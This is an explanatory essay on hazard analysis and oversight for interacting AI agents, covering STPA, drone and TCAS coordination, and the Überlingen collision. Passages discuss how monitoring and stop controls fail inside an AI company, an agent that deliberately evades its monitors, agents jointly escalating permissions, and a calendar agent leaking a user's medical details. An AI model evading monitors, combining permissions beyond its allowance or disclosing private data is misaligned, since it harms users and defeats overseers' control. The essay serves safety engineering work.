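# Coordinating and overseeing multiple interacting AI agents in safety-critical systems

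## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

Aircraft, driverless taxi fleets, drone teams and chemical plants all depend on several autonomous components acting at the same time. Since 2025, companies have also deployed large numbers of agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and some of these agents now hand work to one another. Safety engineers can draw on decades of accident investigations, but most of the evidence on interacting language-model agents dates from the past few years.

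An agent is a software component or machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage to property or the environment. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if a gust of wind happens to separate them. Engineers work on hazards because they can control the spacing of aircraft but not the wind.

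Coordination means whatever makes the agents' actions compatible, whether shared rules, messages, a central planner or fixed roles. Oversight is people's ability to see what agents are doing, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Much of the trouble comes from having to do this in time.

### A collision with nothing broken

In an invented example, three drones, A, B and C, survey the edge of a wildfire with cameras while a crewed helicopter drops water in the same valley. A planning agent that runs on a language model divides the fire's edge into stretches and sends each drone a route. One operator, parked at the mouth of the valley, watches all three drones on a screen and can order any of them to land.

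Drone A is flying north and drone B is flying south, straight towards each other at the same height. They are 120 metres apart and closing at 30 metres a second, which leaves four seconds to avoid a collision. Both run the same avoidance rule: if something blocks the path, move sideways towards the clearer air. Both detect thick smoke to the west, so both move east, A to its right and B to its left. Each still detects the other ahead and moves further east. They collide, and the wreckage falls through the airspace where a helicopter is working.

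An investigator would find no faulty component. The sensors measured correctly, the motors responded, and the avoidance software ran as written. The manufacturer had tested the avoidance rule hundreds of times against masts, trees and aircraft that held their course, and it had worked every time. But the rule fails when both aircraft use it, and nobody had written a requirement for how two such aircraft should behave together.

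### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this kind of event a component interaction accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). She distinguishes it from a component failure accident, in which some part stops doing its job. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software both met their specifications.

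By her definitions, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function as stated in its requirements. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore meet its requirements and still have an accident if those requirements leave something out.

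Reliability is still hard to achieve when a task has many steps. Suppose a survey flight takes 20 steps, each works 99% of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all 20 work is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, so nearly one flight in five contains a failed step. Each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time for the whole flight to succeed 99% of the time. These figures depend on the assumption of independence. The original 82% would rise to 99% if all 20 steps always failed together, say because of one bad battery, and fall to 80% if no flight ever had more than one failure.

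None of these percentages measures danger. A blurred photograph is a failed step, but it hurts nobody. The collision happened even though every step succeeded. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A system can also be unreliable but safe. A drone that lands whenever its camera fogs up surveys poorly, but it may be quite safe if the ground below is clear. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it does because the pressure inside is higher.

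In ordinary speech, the lander's software was faulty because its requirements were wrong. But the software met those requirements, and this distinction changes what engineers should do. Testing the software against its requirements would have found no fault, and a second copy would have shut down the engines at the same moment. To find the problem, someone had to examine the legs and the engine control together.

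Leveson extends the argument to people with the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, after leaving port with its bow doors open. The people who decided on the ship's design, berth, timetable and loading each acted sensibly on what they knew, and none of them knew how their decisions would combine. The example is less clear-cut than the lander, because the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. But the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light showing whether they were closed, so one man's absence was enough for the ship to sail with them open.

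The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and the other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly reaches the rest. He concluded that systems with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two properties but reject his conclusion that the accidents are inevitable, since designers can often reduce both. In their example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts how one sector passes an aircraft to the next, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This wide spacing reduces the number of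 aircraft the system can handle.

A similar gap opens with permissions. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models what a set of agents can bring about as a closure: start with the abilities they hold, add whatever those abilities jointly make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. Suppose there is one rule, that abilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce a forbidden outcome $f$. Then

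$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

In the valley, $u_1$ might be permission to edit the map of closed airspace, and $u_2$ permission to fly a drone anywhere the map leaves open. An agent with only $u_1$ cannot move a drone, and an agent with only $u_2$ cannot enter the helicopter's airspace. If both agents are in one system, the first can mark that airspace as open and the second can then fly a drone into it, even though each agent passed its own check.

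Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security engineers have long known the pattern as privilege escalation. He also examined 900 recorded runs from public tests of software agents and found that 42.6% contained steps needing several abilities at once. The structure is therefore common in such tasks, but the figure does not measure how often the combination is dangerous.

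### Three kinds of component

How much engineers can establish about a system in advance depends partly on what its components are. Conventional control software, such as the autopilot that holds a drone's height, follows explicit rules and produces the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. Engineers can state a property, such as that the autopilot never commands a bank steeper than 30 degrees, and in favourable cases prove it for every input the specification allows. But they can prove a property without having chosen the right one. For example, an engineer could have proved that the Mars lander's software always shut down the engines on a signal from the legs.

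A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. The drones might use a neural network, trained on thousands of labelled pictures, to pick out the helicopter in camera images. After training, the network is predictable only in the weak sense that it normally gives the same answer to the same image. Nobody can fully specify what a helicopter looks like through smoke, so nobody can fully prove that the network will recognise one. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some networks, such as that a slight change in brightness will not alter the answer for a particular image. For the rest, engineers rely on measured error rates, which hold only as far as the next fire resembles the test pictures.

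A language-model agent, such as the planning agent, takes instructions in ordinary language and acts through software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, lists ways these agents are unreliable: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence, and change their behaviour when a request is worded slightly differently. An agent can also produce different outcomes from the same starting point, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability, and testers need repeated runs to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

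Engineers can prove more about the software around the model than about the model itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from its harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions and decides which actions to allow. Ordinary code in the harness can reject every route through the helicopter's airspace, and engineers can verify that it will do so whatever text the model produces. They still cannot prove that the model will choose sensibly among the remaining routes.

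The drones that collided ran only conventional software, so this kind of accident can happen without unpredictable components. Such components do, however, add to the interactions that someone has to foresee. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that groups of language models can reach very different results when only the order in which they respond changes, and that using larger models does not fix this. They conclude that a system's safety depends more on the pattern of interaction than on the quality of any model. This is too strong as a general rule, because the quality of individual agents also matters. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-agent pipeline in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. Bajaj and colleagues are also concerned with decisions about credit, hiring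 and health care, which are very different from controlling machines that share airspace.

Practice is also at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes stability among multiple agents in its ten principles for managing agents and classes methods for multi-agent systems among the least mature.

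### Who governs the agents

In the wildfire example, the fire service owns the drones and the planning agent. It may not own the helicopter, and it does not own a drone that a hobbyist launches to film the flames. Reid and colleagues use such differences to classify deployments by how much governance any two interacting agents are sure to share. They wrote about language-model agents in business and make no claims about other machines, but the question of who can govern which agent also applies to drones.

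Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, and it can inspect their records, test the whole system before use, and shut it all down. The drones in the example could still collide, but the fire service would have the means to find out why and change the rule.

Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents within rules they have agreed. Each loses direct control over the others' agents. The fire service could no longer look inside the helicopter company's software, test the combined system without the company, or withdraw a commitment once the company had acted on it. It would have to rely on what the agreement provides, such as joint tests, common message formats and a procedure for disputes. International aviation works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore routinely passes between two national regulators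 and two traffic control systems.

Agents can share a message format and still interpret the same message differently. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer's agent sending an order for coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. For aircraft, the equivalent would be a height of 300 that one side takes as feet above the ground and the other as metres above sea level.

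In open environments, no authority or agreement binds every agent. No one can require the other agents to identify themselves, join a test or stop. It may also be impossible to tell how many parties are present. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found over 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 people behind them. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the incentives with a hypothetical in which a hundred fishing boats hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with the catch, and nobody penalises them. The example shows why good behaviour by most agents may not last where nothing supports it.

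An organisation can also be wrong about which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs its whole system when a customer has quietly sent their own agent to deal with it. The same happens to the fire service when the hobbyist's drone enters the valley. The operator can land drones A, B and C but has no control over the fourth.

### What people do

What people can prevent depends on when they oversee an agent. One option is to require their approval before each action, which suits decisions that are rare and hard to undo, such as moving the survey to the other side of the helicopter's flight path. But approval takes time and attention. Reid and colleagues describe how a stream of requests wears down people's scrutiny until they approve by reflex, and a drone with four seconds left to act cannot wait for an answer.

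Another role is to watch the agents, which act unless a person stops them. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, and have both the authority and the means to act. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to halt an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that are not yet final. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control. The operator in the valley had such a button but could see only two converging dots on a screen.

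The remaining role for a person is to decide before take-off where each drone may fly, what the planning agent may change, and when a drone must land. Afterwards, the same person or another reviews the records and adjusts these limits. The agents' speed is not an obstacle here, but the limits cover only what somebody thought of, and the review may come after someone has been hurt. The records can also be hard to interpret when several agents shared the work, because no single log contains the whole chain of decisions.

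One operator will often hold all three roles, each for different actions. Reid and colleagues suggest dividing the actions by risk, with automatic rules for those that are minor and reversible and human review for those that are serious, unusual or irreversible. A sidestep looks minor and reversible, so no person would have reviewed it under that scheme. A separate height band for each drone, fixed before takeoff, could have prevented the collision.

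## Finding unsafe interactions before a system is used

The fire service would have set those height bands only if somebody had foreseen the collision. Engineers look for possible accidents in advance with methods called hazard analyses. The two most common are fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis, and both trace accidents mainly to failed parts.

### Starting from a broken part

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works backward from an accident to its causes. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes the procedure. The analyst writes the accident at the top, puts the events that could cause it underneath, links them with "and" or "or", and continues down until every branch ends in a basic event such as a dead battery. The analyst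 can then use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. With a failure rate for each basic event, engineers can calculate how likely the accident is.

Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out what each failure would do to the system. Each failure is scored on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely anyone is to detect it. Engineers combine the scores into a risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first.

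Both methods suit a broken motor better than the collision in the valley, where the avoidance software on A and B did not fail. Whenever smoke lies on one side, both drones move to the other side and collide. An analyst might assume that two drones meeting head-on will collide only if the software fails on both, since one drone moving aside is enough. If the software on each drone fails once in 1,000 encounters, independently of the other, the fault tree gives a collision rate of one in a million. If smoke causes a collision in one encounter in 50, the true rate is at least 20,000 times that estimate.

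An analyst who had already thought of this could add a branch to the fault tree for "both drones move the same way", but a search through the ways that parts fail is unlikely to suggest it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues set both methods aside for this reason when they analysed an AI coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They add that a fault tree needs a clear triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually.

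### STPA, step by step

Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks for commands that would put the system in a hazardous state, whether or not anything has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the valley, the losses include a death and a destroyed aircraft. One hazard is that two aircraft come within, say, 50 metres of each other, and another is that a drone enters the helicopter's airspace. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as that aircraft must stay at least 50 metres apart. Carlucci and colleagues add a constraint that if two aircraft do come within 50 metres, something must detect this and separate them.

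The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, describes its elements. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions with a control algorithm and relies on a process model, its beliefs about the process and its surroundings. In the valley, the operator can order any drone to land, the planning agent sends routes, and the avoidance software on each drone steers it around obstacles. The diagram already shows a weakness, because no line connects the avoidance software on drone A to that on drone B.

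A process model can be wrong even when every part works. The software on A treats anything ahead as an object that will not change course, which was true of every mast, tree and aircraft in the manufacturer's tests.

In the third step, the analyst considers how each control action could cause a hazard. Thomas lists four types of unsafe control action: a controller does not give an action that safety requires, gives one that is unsafe, gives an action too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry has to state the circumstances, since no designer would include an action that was always unsafe; moving east, for example, is the right response to a tree.

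The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act this way, and to write constraints that prevent them. The table shows this for one control action, drone A's sidestep.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A holds its course with B straight ahead | Smoke hides B from A's sensors | Drones must report their positions to one another by radio |
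| Given wrongly | A moves east while B also moves east | A's software assumes that B will hold its course | Two drones that meet head-on must sidestep in opposite directions |
| Wrong time or order | A starts to move one second before impact | A's software waits for several images to confirm what is ahead | A drone must start its sidestep at least three seconds before impact |
| Wrong duration | A keeps moving east into the helicopter's airspace | A's software has no map of that airspace | A drone must end every sidestep before it reaches that airspace |

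The constraints can create new problems. With smoke to the west, the rule about opposite directions sends one drone into the smoke, so the analyst must analyze the changed design again. The fire service may prefer to lose a drone in smoke rather than risk wreckage falling near a helicopter. Constraints that involve two components can go into interface contracts, which state what each component may assume and must guarantee.

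The analyst then repeats the exercise for the planning agent's routes and the operator's order to land. That order would be unsafe if it came too late, and with four seconds between detection and impact, it nearly always would. The drones need to fly further apart or be able to avoid each other without the operator, because telling the operator to be quicker would not solve the problem.

### When several controllers share the work

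The table's second row describes the collision, but that row was easy to write because the accident was already known. Ordinary STPA examines one controller's actions at a time, so an analyst examining A's sidestep must think to include B's sidestep among the circumstances.

Suppose two drones, A and B, can each hold course, move east or move west. They collide in three of the nine possible combinations, when both make the same choice. Each of A's options is safe with two of B's options and causes a collision with the third, so an analyst who considers A's options alone has no reason to prefer one over another.

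Johnson (2017) argued in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* that when controllers' decisions depend on one another, safety depends partly on how they coordinate, and that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on examining this. He therefore extended Leveson's approach to cover coordination directly. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies the extended method to multi-drone missions at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observations there revealed degraded communication, unclear roles, and mismatches between what the operators and the autonomous agents intended. An analysis that looked only for faulty parts would probably miss the last two.

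STPA-Teaming extends the analysis to controllers that share authority or pass it between them. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) bases its framework on human teams, whose members take on roles, change who is in charge of what, keep a common understanding, and help one another finish tasks. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) turns this framework into a method. The analyst adds nine kinds of team interaction to the control structure, looks for unsafe combinations of actions, and traces their causes.

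The search covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the valley, a gap exists if the operator and the planning agent each leave it to the other to keep the drones away from the hobbyist's drone. Drones A and B have overlapping authority because either may resolve the same conflict. A transfer could go wrong if the operator takes over B halfway through a sidestep. A mismatch could follow if the planning agent keeps sending routes to B while the operator believes B is under manual control.

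The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of drones. If each drone has three options, three drones have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps this manageable by considering combinations at a more abstract level, and software can do part of the work.

Kopeikin tested the method on a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones, and it found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method is better. He developed it himself, and a second analysis of almost any complicated system will probably find something new. A stronger test would give separate teams the same system and the same amount of time, with only some of them using the extension.

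### Comparisons with older methods

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim that in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found everything those methods found and more. One of these comparisons, by Leveson and others in 2014, analyzed an aircraft's wheel brakes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards that a standard aerospace safety process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The people who developed the method made this comparison too.

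Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment, although they too had an interest in the result because they had developed software to support STPA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, in which they had to list safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows.

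| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Students using STPA listed nearly twice as many requirements as students using fault trees and took about a third longer. The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

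The three figures in the first column add up to 100%, so each is a method's share of everything the students wrote down. There was no complete list of correct requirements to compare against, so a method that encourages long lists would score well even if many entries were trivial. Each figure is also an average of only three group reports. The second column is harder to inflate with repetition, and STPA's lead over failure modes analysis is small in that column.

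That column also counts against the handbook's claim, because STPA missed an average of 30% of the types that the three methods found between them. The students were beginners, and experts might have done better, but an organisation new to STPA will have beginners too. The results support adding STPA to the older methods more than replacing them.

### Objections

The results of STPA depend heavily on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they argue that this is normal for qualitative methods and that STPA at least lets others check each judgement. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Such a structure would reveal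 that nobody had considered a late sidestep by drone B, but it would not help if the analysts had left the hobbyist's drone out of the diagram.

Critics also object that STPA gives no probabilities. A fire service that can fix only three of 40 problems needs some way to choose. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they had no data on how often the relevant events occur and thought estimates would look more precise than they were. This is a fair reply for new systems, since nobody knows before the first flight how often smoke will lie on one side of two approaching drones, and the fault tree's estimate of one in a million was worse than having no estimate.

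But the fire service still has to choose. Berger's *STPA Guide*, which works through an example with autonomous work machines, offers optional extensions that include a risk priority number like the one in failure modes analysis. Engineers can use this number to produce a ranking, though the ranking still rests on their judgement. They can also calculate probabilities with a fault tree for motors and batteries, where manufacturers have good failure records, and use STPA for the interactions.

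The analysis can also become too large to use. Each control action has four entries, so 30 actions produce 120, and each unsafe entry can have several causes. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model simple because a full one would have been too dense for their purpose. Analysts usually deal with this by starting with a few large blocks and adding detail where it matters. But an analyst who drew the valley's three drones as a single block would miss the collision between two of them.

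Automation may help with the volume of work. According to *FASR* (2026), analysts still do most of STPA by hand, which is slow and prone to error. The paper describes a tool that automatically identifies unsafe control actions from an engineering model of the system.

### Applying hazard analysis to language-model agents

The method suits language-model agents fairly well, because they act through tools and get feedback from them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. It uses the calendar and email tools as intended, but using them together discloses the user's private medical information.

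Their analysis starts from what each affected person values. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the losses are a leak for the user and a delay for the colleagues. The researchers turn these losses into requirements, and then into rules precise enough for software to enforce. One rule forbids any email from containing details that are private to someone other than its recipient. Another requires the agent to send one email to each attendee immediately after every change to an event. A program outside the agent would check every tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it.

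A similar rule would help with the permissions problem in the valley, where one agent could open the helicopter's airspace on the map and another could then fly a drone into it. After any change to the map, the fire service could block all new routes until the operator confirms the change.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules by having a program search a formal model for violations in every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result depends on correct labels, because the rules let the medical appointment through if the calendar marks it as public. The test also covered only a model of an agent, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would check a real agent's calls. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a November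 survey, still lists a deployed version, studies with developers and evaluation in real workflows as future work.

Carlucci and colleagues looked at a larger system, a coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They built a generic version from public documents, with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action they found is that the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. Tests of the AI model would not reveal either delay, because both come from how the organisation works.

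They also used two related methods. With the first, they checked plans and policies for missing responsibilities and found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. With the second, they examined how ordinary variations in work can add up. This analysis suggested that a company might gradually grant more exceptions, remove alerts that had never caught anything, and give reviewers more code than they could read carefully. Each change could be reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once.

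Carlucci and colleagues derived these possibilities from documents, and they say that only the companies have the data to confirm them. The method for studying ordinary variation also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, so an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would need a different kind of analysis.

### Analyses that language models draft

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Results so far depend on how much of the analysis the model does. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed individual tasks with high accuracy when tested against analyses built by engineers and researchers. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried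 out analyses on their own, and both showed weaknesses.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work differently. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each control action can be unsafe, and the model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. However, the model can still leave a controller out of the structure or fill an entry with nonsense.

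The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions it listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list is not necessarily better. When they had the tool analyse itself, it listed 48 unsafe control actions from a 227-word description and 80 from a 490-word description of the same components.

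The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist. Adding 21 specific instructions about how to do hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest left it almost unchanged, at 1.05. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and no practising safety engineers have scored the same analyses for comparison. All five models in the comparison across systems date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do better, but nobody can tell how much better without scores from safety engineers.

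Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest causal scenarios for their own analysis, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. A missing scenario is much harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing their own list of hazards before they read the model's.

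## Rules that stop agents from choosing conflicting actions

The hazard analysis of the valley led to a rule that two drones meeting head-on must sidestep in opposite directions. The rule does not specify which drone goes east. Drone A, flying north, and drone B, flying south, can each sidestep east or west, which gives four possible combinations.

| | B moves east | B moves west |
|---|---|---|
| A moves east | Collision | Safe |
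| A moves west | Safe | Collision |

Neither drone can pick the safe side alone, however good its sensors are. Giving both the same avoidance rule led to the collision. Choosing at random would help a little, but the drones would still choose the same side half the time. If they could choose again every second, their first three attempts would all fail one time in eight.

The drones need something that makes them choose different actions, and the simplest option is a convention, such as always turning right. A's right is east and B's right is west, so they pass safely without communicating. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar convention for height, in which eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones.

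A convention works only if both agents recognise the same situation. Turning right suits a head-on meeting, but when one aircraft overtakes another, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best pair of turns is less clear. Conventions also don't account for local conditions, such as the smoke to the west.

Messages are more flexible. A could announce that it is going east, and B could then go west, or climb if the smoke is too thick. But both drones might announce "east" at the same moment, so they also need a tie-break, such as having the drone with the higher serial number give way. The numbers can be arbitrary as long as they differ and each drone has access to both.

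Messages can also get lost. Suppose A announces that it will go east and waits for B to confirm. B sends the confirmation but cannot tell whether it arrived, so B needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and proved in the 1970s that no number of messages solves it if any message can get lost. Designers therefore have agents repeat their messages, and they decide in advance what an agent does when it receives nothing.

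### How TCAS II pairs a climb with a descent

Airliners have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, since the 1990s. It coordinates aircraft using messages and a tie-break. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and works independently of both. It gives advice, which the pilots then carry out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described how it works in a 2011 guide.

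The TCAS unit first finds other aircraft by sending out radio queries, about once a second when traffic is close. The transponder on each nearby aircraft replies, normally with its height. The unit calculates the distance from how long the reply takes and estimates the direction with a special antenna. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

The unit then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau:

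$$\tau=\frac{\text{distance between the aircraft}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If two aircraft are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second, tau is 35 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the unit warns the crew of traffic when tau falls to 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory, which recommends a manoeuvre, when it falls to 35. It applies a similar test to height, so an aircraft passing far above does not set off an alert.

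Tau alone gives too late a warning when aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 10 knots, tau would not fall to 35 seconds until they were about 180 metres apart. The unit can therefore also issue an advisory when the aircraft are within a set distance, 1.1 nautical miles at these heights, however slowly they are converging.

Next, the unit chooses between up and down. It projects the other aircraft's path and calculates where its own aircraft would be after a climb and after a descent, assuming the pilot reacts within five seconds. It normally picks whichever gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's height if it can get enough separation otherwise. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that is sufficient, such as a descent of 1,500 feet a minute rather than 2,500 if both would be enough.

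Katz and colleagues give two reasons why the designers chose vertical manoeuvres. Airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than sideways, and a climb or descent keeps the aircraft on its route. Vertical manoeuvres also make coordination easier, because "up" means the same thing to both crews, while one pilot's right may be the other's left.

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first unit to identify a threat chooses a direction and sends the other unit a message ruling it out. If it chooses a climb, for instance, it transmits the equivalent of "do not climb" once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. The second unit must then choose a descent, but it still decides how steep.

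Occasionally both units identify the threat at the same moment and both choose to climb. The unit with the higher Mode S address, a number unique to each transponder, then reverses its choice. Katz and colleagues describe this arrangement as a leader and a follower. In theory, two aircraft could do better by pooling their measurements and calculating the best joint manoeuvre, but this needs more communication and computing, and it becomes difficult when the measurements are uncertain.

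An advisory that was right at first can become wrong if one aircraft does something unexpected. Version 7.0 of the software, which came into use around 2000, therefore allowed a pair of units to swap their advisories during an encounter. Only the unit with the lower address could start the swap, and only once.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

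| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, which the pilot starts two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
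| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard, because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. TCAS had coordinated its two advisories correctly. The controller's order would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact and would have passed that far below.

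The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first advisory, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, but the controller then repeated his order to descend, and the descent steepened. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was to the left.

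The controller did not know about the advisories because only the crews could tell him, and he did not hear the Boeing crew's report. He was also doing the work of several people. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit managers had tolerated for years, and a delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. To handle all three aircraft, he had to move between two workstations that used different radio frequencies.

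Maintenance that night had disabled the on-screen warning of converging aircraft and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. A warning sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before impact, but nobody there heard it.

The crew's manuals partly supported their decision to follow the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual called visual lookout and the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. International documents warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory but left pilots free to use their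 best judgement. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

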